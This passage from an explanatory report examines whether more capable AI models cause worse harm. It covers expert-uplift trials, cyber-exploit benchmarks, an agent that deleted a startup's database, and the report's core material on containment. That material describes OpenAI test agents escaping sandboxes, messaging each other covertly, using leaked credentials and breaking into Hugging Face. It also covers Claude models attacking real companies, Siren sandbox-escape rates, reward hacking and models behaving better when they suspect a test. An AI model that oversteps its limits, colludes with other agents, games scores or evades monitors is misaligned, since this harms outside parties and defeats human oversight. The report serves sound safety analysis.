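The newest of the three models did best, but Opus 4.6 did worse than the model it replaced. The groups were so small that a few strong or weak participants could explain differences of this size. Conditions also varied, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 working hours over four days and the others had three days. Fewer errors may not mean more harm, because even the best protocols had two critical failures and none would have worked as written.

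Anthropic also asks specialists to rate how much a model helps them on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it provides rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could. The median rating was 2 for Mythos Preview and, among biology experts, also 2 for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that the experts who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower.

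Uplift in biology may therefore be leveling off, at least for experts. Scores on a virology test have also barely changed between releases. Human experts average about 22% on it, while Mythos Preview scored 57% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. On a revised version, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. But a handful of experts using a five-point scale could easily miss moderate progress, and releases a few months apart may not differ much in capability.

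Uplift could level off even if models keep improving. Suppose a project needs a sound plan and successful laboratory work. A novice has a 10% chance of getting the plan right and a 5% chance of managing the laboratory work, so the overall chance of success is 0.5% if the two are independent. A model that raises the chance of a sound plan to 80% raises the overall chance to 4%. Even a model that always got the plan right would raise it only to 5%, so any further increase would require help with the laboratory work.

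*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares what an attacker needs to the rungs of a ladder. An attacker already has some rungs, such as money, expertise or equipment, and a model can add some of the missing ones. It can explain how to enrich uranium but can't supply centrifuges. The same model may therefore do little for a novice and a lot for a well-equipped laboratory that lacks one piece of knowledge. Cyberattacks have fewer physical steps, so the limit on how much a model can help is higher.

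### Whether novices or experts gain more

The cyber trial suggests, on limited evidence, that novices gain more. Expert biologists who tested Mythos Preview also had the impression that the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field.

Results from later models support the warning. In tests of chemical weapons tasks with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that people with more scientific expertise benefited more from the model, though non-experts did significantly better than a group with only internet access. Five teams of non-experts also used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Testers of Mythos 5.1 noticed that users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while other users carried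 those errors forward.

Expertise may matter less when the user is already a trained scientist in a neighboring field. In a harmless exercise on protecting rice from an engineered disease, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI and gave every pair Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

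In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the non-specialists' work. Every team in both exercises had access to the model, so the results measure how far the model closed the gap between specialists and other biologists. They don't measure how much more it helps than the internet alone.

These findings are compatible if who benefits most depends on how hard the task is. Novices can gain more than experts on easy tasks, because experts could do those anyway. On hard tasks, a user may need some expertise to succeed even with the model's help.

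### More harm per attempt and more attempts

A more capable model can increase the damage from misuse in two ways. It can make each attempt more likely to succeed or more damaging, and it can lead more people to make an attempt. Both raise expected harm, but only the first necessarily raises harm given a failure.

Suppose 100 people would try to commit some crime whether or not they had a model, and each success does $10 million of damage. If 1% succeed without a model and 3% succeed with one, the model's help adds 2% of $10 million, or $200,000, to the expected damage from each person. For all 100 people, it adds $20 million.

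Now suppose the model also draws in 100 beginners who would not have tried without it, and 1% of them succeed. Each beginner adds $100,000 of harm on average, so total added harm rises to $30 million, while the average for the 200 people falls to $150,000. The model causes more harm overall even though its average failure is less harmful.

Anthropic's safety thresholds for chemical and biological weapons make a similar distinction. The lower threshold covers models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known types of weapons. The higher one covers models that help more capable groups, such as expert-backed teams, make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not reach the higher threshold, citing weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgment. It concluded that Mythos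 5.1 may cross the lower one.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* likewise distinguishes widening the range of potential users from what it calls raising the ceiling, where experts use agents to test many more designs than they could before. An expert might have succeeded without help, so a trial that counts only successes would show little uplift, even if the model made the result much more dangerous.

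A large uplift among novices may also raise overall risk by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future trial like Hong's with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The largest trials recruited mostly novices or people with moderate technical skill, so they provide little evidence of how much more damage an expert could do with a model's help. GovAI recommends piloting trials of expert uplift now, because they will be substantially harder to design and run.

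## More damage with the same access

An AI agent can do damage directly, while advice does harm only if a person acts on it. How much damage an agent does depends on the model's skill and on what the agent can access. Skill and access tend to rise together, so researchers isolate the effect of skill by changing only the model and keeping the tools, time and permissions the same, just as crash tests compare cars at the same speed.

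### Simulated theft from smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that automatically holds and moves cryptocurrency on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers share. If the code has a flaw, a thief may be able to take the money, and the loss can be priced exactly, which is much harder to do for most software attacks.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, which scores agents by how much simulated money they steal. It contains 405 smart contracts that real attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. Each agent works on a private copy of the blockchain, with the same tools and a 60-minute limit. In the main results, each model gets eight attempts at each contract.

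Models may have read about the older thefts in training, so Xiao and colleagues report separately on contracts that attackers robbed after the models' training data ended. Over a year, agents' success rate on these contracts rose from 2% to 55.88%, and the total they took rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million. The later figures combine the best results of three models. Claude Opus 4.5, the best single model, took $3.7 million from 13 of the 20 contracts that postdated its own training data.

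GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited the same flaw in a contract called FPC, so a pass/fail test would score them equally. But GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 also looked for other places where the flaw applied.

### More successes and more money per success

An agent has already failed, in the sense that matters here, when it sets out to rob a contract. Many of those attempts take nothing, so the average damage has two parts:

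harm given a failure = share of attempts that succeed × average loss per success

Suppose two models each attack ten contracts that hold $1 million apiece. The older model succeeds twice and takes $200,000 each time, an average of $40,000 per attack. The newer one succeeds six times and takes $500,000 each time, an average of $300,000. The damage rises 7.5-fold, though successes only triple, because the newer model also takes more money each time it succeeds.

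In SCONE-bench, the total rose about 920-fold over the year and the share of contracts robbed rose about 28-fold, so the average amount per success rose about 33-fold. Most of that last increase probably comes from which contracts the agents robbed. FPC and one other contract made up 92% of the $4.6 million, and the remaining 17 successes averaged about $22,000. A model that could already rob those 17 contracts would raise its total about tenfold by also robbing FPC.

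Among 48 contracts that attackers robbed in 2025, Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the size of the loss and the complexity of the code. They concluded that the loss depends mainly on how much money the contract holds.

The FPC comparison is better evidence that a more skilled model takes more per success, because both models attacked the same target, but it covers only one contract. The two models also come from different companies, so the threefold gap may partly reflect how long each tends to keep going after a first success.

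In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues updated the test with 12 newer thefts (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. This total is not comparable with the earlier $4.6 million, because the contracts are different and some hold far more money. Cheng and colleagues report that the latest models succeed more often and take more from a given flaw. But Mythos Preview led largely because it was the only model to succeed on all 12 contracts.

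They also estimate that the total has doubled every 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. With so few contracts, one or two that hold a lot of money can double the total several times at once, so this rate is a poor guide to how fast the damage from a typical attack is rising.

Every contract in both sets had a flaw that someone had already exploited. Xiao and colleagues also ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total, or about $1.30 per contract. Each GPT-5 run cost $1.22 on average. An agent attacking contracts at random in October 2025 would therefore have done very little damage per attempt and earned barely more than it cost to run.

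### Getting further with the same flaw

Cheng and colleagues also report results from ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. Every model gets the same 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Chrome, with the same tools and the same limit of 300 turns. Automatic checks grade each result by severity, from triggering the flaw to taking control of the whole V8 process, which in a browser is roughly one tab.

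All the models could reach or trigger the flaws, but only those released since Claude Opus 4.6 got any further. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model that ran with the standard tools gained full control with any of them.

In July 2026, a joint assessment by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed that Mythos Preview was no longer unusual (CAISI, 2026). The strongest models gained full control with an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never gained full control.

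A related benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. Both used the same Anthropic coding tool, so the difference is due to the model.

These tests are closer to the second mechanism than SCONE-bench is, because the flaw is fixed and only how the model exploits it varies. They leave out the work of finding a flaw. V8's developers patched the flaws in ExploitBench long ago, so an attacker would need a new flaw or a victim who had not updated.

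### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a larger target called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Every model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes.

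AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first results in which a model finished the attack. AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of that model, and the joint assessment with CAISI added results for models from summer 2026.

| Model | Reported | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
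|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | not given | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest U.S. models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

CAISI does not name the strongest models, but The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the range, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

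The average number of steps completed probably understates the difference in harm. An intruder who gets halfway may be able to do some damage, but one who finishes controls the whole network. The strongest models in July averaged less than twice as many steps as Opus 4.6, yet they finished most of their attempts, while Opus 4.6 never finished one.

The gap between models also depends on how long they run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests in which GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The two would have ranked as equals in a test that ended there. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skills for the next step or the ability to keep a long task going.

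The same pattern appears in other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models from several generations on software, mathematics, medicine and security tasks, with much larger token budgets than usual. At the large budgets, newer models usually scored higher, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. Tests with small budgets could miss much of that progress. Running time is part of an agent's access, so an extra day of running can add more potential damage when the model is more capable.

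The same number of tokens also costs different amounts with different models. At July 2026 prices, a full-length attempt on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts might narrow the gap, but they help little if the model stalls at the same step each time.

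### A harder network

The Last Ones is an easy target. AISI built a route through it, nobody defends it, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. So AISI built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted route. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had broken into it without human help.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, the leader on the older network in July, failed every time. With the same goal and starting access, changing the model changed the outcome from no control of the protected systems to administrator control.

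The two successful models also differed in speed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded at least half the time, but GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded less than half the time. Although their success rates were identical, this difference would matter to a company whose staff might notice an intruder on the second day.

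Zero Energy is still easier to attack than many real networks. It had automatic protection software but no security team to respond, and AISI had to turn off one of the usual Windows protections. A configuration error also made the network easier than planned by giving the models more reach, although GPT-5.6 Sol still failed on it. The models only had to obtain an administrator's credential, and they did not go on to steal or destroy anything.

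Researchers told the agents to attack in all of these simulations. In the network tests, they also switched off the safeguards on the closed models, which are available only through their developers. The results show how much damage such an agent could do if someone misused it or if it attacked without being told to, but not how often either happens.

### Accidents that take no skill

Skill matters in an attack because the target has defenses. An agent with permission to delete its operator's database has no defenses to overcome, so a mistaken command does the same damage whichever model issues it.

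PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had an accident of this kind in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database, Crane wrote that the agent took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the hosting provider.

The command did so much damage because Railway let it erase a storage volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blames the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway later recovered the data from its own backups, which the agent could not reach.

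Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but deleting the database took none of the skill that test measures. The same command would have erased the same data if a much weaker model or a tired engineer had run it. Stronger models make similar mistakes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists a case in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder path wrong and deleted its user's home directory.

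Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested this point without using an AI model. They wrote a library of common mistakes, such as removing a table or deleting every row, and ran them by script on four widely used database systems. With default permissions and no backup, 68 of the 80 mistakes permanently destroyed protected records. With the minimum backup that each system's makers recommend, none did. That is partly because the researchers made each backup just before the mistake, so there was no new work to lose. But the mistakes were identical in both conditions, so the whole difference in lasting damage came from the backups.

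In a second experiment, Kaya and colleagues gave database tasks with hidden hazards to small models that could run on one laptop. With default permissions, the share of trials that ended in permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four main models. The choice of model mainly affected how often accidents happened, which is part of the failure rate. None of the models was close to the frontier, so the experiment cannot show whether stronger models have fewer accidents.

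The counterexample is weaker for the events that led up to the command. The agent at PocketOS was working on a test copy of the system when a credential did not match. A less resourceful agent might have stopped there, but this one found another credential in an unrelated file, with far broader permissions than the task needed, and used it to make the deletion.

Even a small model can use a stray credential. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B used a planted administrator password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it came across one. A more capable agent can probably find more such openings, so the access that matters is everything it can get into, which may be much more than its operator meant to allow.

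An agent's access limits the loss it can cause, and its skill determines how close it can get to that limit. Suppose an agent can reach $1 million worth of data or money. Accidentally deleting all of it costs $1 million with any model that can run a command. A theft might cost $50,000 on average with one model and $800,000 with a better one, but no model can take more than $1 million unless it gains access to something else. If that limit holds, further gains in capability eventually stop adding damage. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 smart contracts, so a better model could increase the loss only by taking more from each.

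How much capability raises average harm depends on the mix of failures. Suppose 98 of every 100 failures are accidents that cost $1,000 each, and two are attacks that cost $10,000 each with an older model and $500,000 each with a newer one. The average rises from $1,180 to $10,980, although the typical failure still costs $1,000. If all the failures were accidents, the average would be $1,000 with either model.

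### Wider access for more useful models

Capability can also raise harm indirectly, because people give a model more access when it can do more useful work with it, as Anthropic's engineers did in their own company. PocketOS is a similar, smaller case. Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers, and Crane said he was using one just as Railway encouraged. These examples show why access grows, but not how much it grows for a given gain in capability.

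The two effects are easy to confuse when a company adopts a better model and widens its permissions in the same month. Suppose the average failure would cost these amounts:

| | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Newer model | $1,500 | $9,000 |

When a company moves from the older model with narrow access to the newer one with wide access, the average failure becomes nine times as costly. The better model accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the wider access for a factor of 6. In dollars, the split depends on which change comes first. The newer model adds $500 if access is still narrow and $3,000 if it is already wide, because a more skilled agent can do more with the same permissions.

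Only the factor of 1.5 supports the claim that capability makes failures worse at the same level of access, and citing the ninefold rise for that claim overstates the effect sixfold. The ninefold rise is the right figure for forecasting how much harm a new model will do once companies adopt it, since nobody would have widened the access for a worse model.

Counting access and capability separately also matters because an operator can reduce one without reducing the other. AISI had given its test agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. After some of them used it to act against real people, AISI paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work in October. Without making the models less capable, AISI tightened internet access,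 began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered the design of its tests.

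## Models that act against their containment

An operator can reduce the harm an agent does by limiting its access, but only if the agent stays within the limits. A more capable model may be better at getting past them, which is the third way capability could make failures worse. For example, an agent that finds one connection blocked can try another. Cars have no counterpart to this, because nothing in a crash looks for a way around the crumple zone.

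### Ability, inclination and intent

Reports of AI models "escaping" often conflate three properties. Ability is whether a model can get past its containment if it tries. Inclination is how often it tries, or uses an opening it happens to find, when nobody has told it to. Strategic intent means acting to thwart the people who oversee it, for example by hiding what it has done or planning around their checks.

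If a tester tells a model to break out of a sandbox and it succeeds, that shows ability but not inclination. Leaving a sandbox that someone left open by mistake takes hardly any ability, though it does show inclination. A model that leaves its sandbox to look up an answer and then openly reports doing so has shown no strategic intent.

A model's ability to act against its containment affects how severe a failure becomes, while its inclination to do so mostly affects how often failures happen. Ability therefore matters most for the claim that harm given a failure rises with capability. Strategic intent could raise both the failure rate and the severity, because a model that hides a failure has more time to do damage before anyone stops it.

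### Why barriers fail together

Suppose an agent has to get past a sandbox, a network filter and a monitoring system before it can do serious damage, and each of them fails once in 100 runs. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000 runs.

Now suppose that once the agent has passed the first barrier, each later one falls half the time. The result is

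1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1 in 400 runs,

which is 2,500 times as often. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one complete breach is about 0.1% in the first case and 92% in the second.

Testing each barrier separately can miss this difference. Suppose that in 98% of runs the agent never tries to get past the barriers, and in the other 2% it is skilled and persistent enough to beat each one half the time. Each barrier then fails in 1% of all runs, as before. But because the same agent attacks all three, they all fail together in 2% × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 of runs, which is again 1 in 400.

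An agent that searches for weak points is more likely to breach its containment, even when the barriers are independent. Suppose a barrier has 50 possible weak points, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being open. An agent that tries one point at random gets through about once in 5,000 runs, while an agent that checks all 50 gets through about once in 100. With three such barriers, the thorough agent is more than 100,000 times as likely to get past them all. An engineer therefore can't state a barrier's failure rate without assuming how thoroughly the agent will search.

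A car's protections are not fully independent either, since a fast enough crash can overwhelm the belt, airbag and cabin together. But engineers can measure how fast cars crash, and a crash does not get faster when the belt holds.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in a sandbox without internet access. It had left out safeguards that it uses in its products, to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model carried out most of the escape and break-in, and some GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part.

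The sandboxes were connected to an internal service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. In May, during training, agents began using the service to leave messages for one another, and by May 26 some had reached the internet through it. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the service, and their heavy use brought it down on July 4. OpenAI's staff closed the gaps they had found, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on July 7. A day later, agents were exchanging messages by a new route and had regained internet access.

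Some agents then looked for ExploitGym answers on Hugging Face. On July 10, one of them found 14 users' credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the others. According to OpenAI's technical report, between July 10 and July 13 the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

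OpenAI detected the activity on July 19, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access and eight days after they first took secrets from Hugging Face's servers. By then, Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement. OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed the messages and the internet access. On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the package service, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The activity went on for almost ten weeks from the first message on May 12.

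Several barriers depended on the package service, so its flaws weakened the agents' separation from each other and from the internet. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an intrusion must be independent of one another.

The messages also linked runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Suppose 500 agents each have a 1 in 500 chance of finding a way out. If they work alone, one gets out on average. If they share what they find, all 500 can get out once one of them finds a way. The chance that at least one does is 63%, so the average number that get out rises to about 316.

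### The causes OpenAI gives

OpenAI traces the models' behavior to four patterns. One is reward hacking, or getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. During a training run that contributed to the research model, complex cheating became more common, and the training rewarded it.

The agents also persisted on tasks that seemed impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents that used the most reasoning effort drove most of the activity.

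OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication came from training that allowed agents to work together. The agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognized it lacked permission. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated that as authorization.

OpenAI also blames the missing safeguards. In a later test, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Both conditions used the same models, so the difference was in their inclination to attack rather than their underlying ability.

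The incident is strong evidence of the agents' ability, since they found and used previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems. It also shows a strong inclination, though under unusual conditions. The test asked for attacks, included tasks with no known solution and had few safeguards.

The evidence of strategic intent is mixed. In its first statement, OpenAI called the models "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). Many of the agents already had the correct answer but kept going for days because they wrongly believed the scoring system required more. This looks like narrow pursuit of a score. But some agents dropped their own tasks and collected credentials and access for the group to use later, which is closer to what people fear from a strategic system. Others refused to take part, and one described the break-in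 as "clearly unethical".

### Open paths in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs (about one in 23,500), in which a model gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

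In all three incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access on. The models got into the organizations' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment. The incidents provide almost no evidence about models' ability to get past containment, because the models had no working barrier to defeat.

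They do provide evidence about what the models are inclined to do, since each model responded differently to signs that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but convinced itself otherwise, then published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real.

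Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised that view in September 2026, after a longer investigation found a fourth incident. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

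The revision is based partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually continued when the researchers reran it. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

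Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The same bad argument would have overcome both the model's own restraint and the check on it, although Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to fool anyone. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior.

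In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time. All three described the environment as simulated, correctly this time, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

A later case shows the same inclination without any misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the AISI tests in which agents used internet access they had deliberately been given to act against real people. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%). This is far above the rate of one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review, but the two figures come from very different sets of tests. In many of the review's runs, the model may never have had a reason to look outside the test environment.

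### The Siren evaluation

Accidents are a poor basis for comparing models because each one happens under different conditions. Siren, an evaluation that Anthropic published in November 2026, tests every model in the same scenarios. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) give a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Something that would help with the task, such as a file or a credential, is outside the sandbox. Nothing in the task gives the model permission to leave.

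Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that Siren combines 26 weakened sandboxes with different tasks and pressures, such as deadlines, to make more than 1,700 scenarios. The six models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. According to 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a stronger sandbox surrounds each weak one to protect real systems.

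Siren counts reaching outside the sandbox separately from misaligned use, which means using what is outside in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. The table uses the figures Faisal reports. For the two older models, the first column gives only a minimum, because a model has to reach outside the sandbox before it can misuse anything there.

| Model | Reached outside | Misaligned use |
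|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | at least 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | at least 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models | 21–32% | 0.6–1.6% |

The four newest models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of scenarios, but they went on to misaligned use in only about 2% to 8% of those cases. Misaligned use fell by a factor of at least 16 compared with Mythos 5.

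Meanwhile, the models became more capable. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding security flaws. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model matches or beats Mythos 5.1 on every security test in the card.

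So these models are more capable but misuse their capabilities less, which counts against any simple claim that models act against their containment more often as they improve. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI counted how often models from several developers broke the rules or scope of security tasks. Every model tried to do so at least sometimes, but more capable models did not try more often. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

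Neither result shows that ability has stopped rising. Siren's sandboxes are deliberately weak, so escaping them takes less skill than escaping a well-built one. AISI also warns that cheating could have worse consequences even if its rate stays constant, because a more capable model may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect.

### What plain instructions change

In Siren, models were 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside their sandbox when the researchers told them the rules. The researchers named the type of sandbox and listed six limits, including an instruction to stop and say so if the task needed something the model did not have. For the four newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less, according to 杨.

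Removing deadlines and warnings about cost from the original task changed how often the models reached outside their containment by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Some of the models may have taken such text as permission, in which case some of this behavior was a misunderstanding.

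Giving the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. The researchers then combined the rules and the reporting tool with an automatic check on each action before it ran. The rate of reaching outside the sandbox fell to between 0% and 3.7%, and misaligned use fell to zero in every model except Mythos 5, where it was 0.1%.

A model with a strong plan to escape would probably not give it up after reading six rules, so these results are some evidence against strategic intent in most of the cases. They are weaker evidence that the model is contained, because the hole in the sandbox is still there. The model can still get out if the operator leaves out an instruction, or if another agent posts a message that seems to override it, as happened at OpenAI.

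### Models that suspect a test

The newest models may have behaved well in Siren partly because they suspected a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

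In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.2 is typical of the newest models, a test they recognize could make them look much better behaved than they are.

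Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference unless it was also told what the test measured, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. One possible reason is that a model may break rules it would otherwise follow if it thinks, for instance, that the test measures its hacking skill.

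Suspicion of being tested probably does not explain the whole improvement in Siren. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 showed almost the same test awareness in Anthropic's audits, yet misaligned use was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and at most 1.6% for Opus 5.5. This comparison assumes the two models were also about equally suspicious in Siren, which the audits can't confirm.

### Strategy, accident or incoherence

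The strategic interpretation is that these incidents are early signs of models working against human control. The main alternative explanations are misconfigured environments, narrow persistence at a task, and errors that serve no goal.

Misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet in Anthropic's tests, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that a company was real. It explains less of the OpenAI incident, in which the agents got through a sandbox that OpenAI had tested.

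Persistence fits more of the evidence. In one of AISI's security tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed because AISI had built those systems securely. As with the unsolved ExploitGym tasks, the model could not reach its goal within the rules, and it kept trying.

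*The Hot Mess of AI* examines the possibility that errors serve no goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

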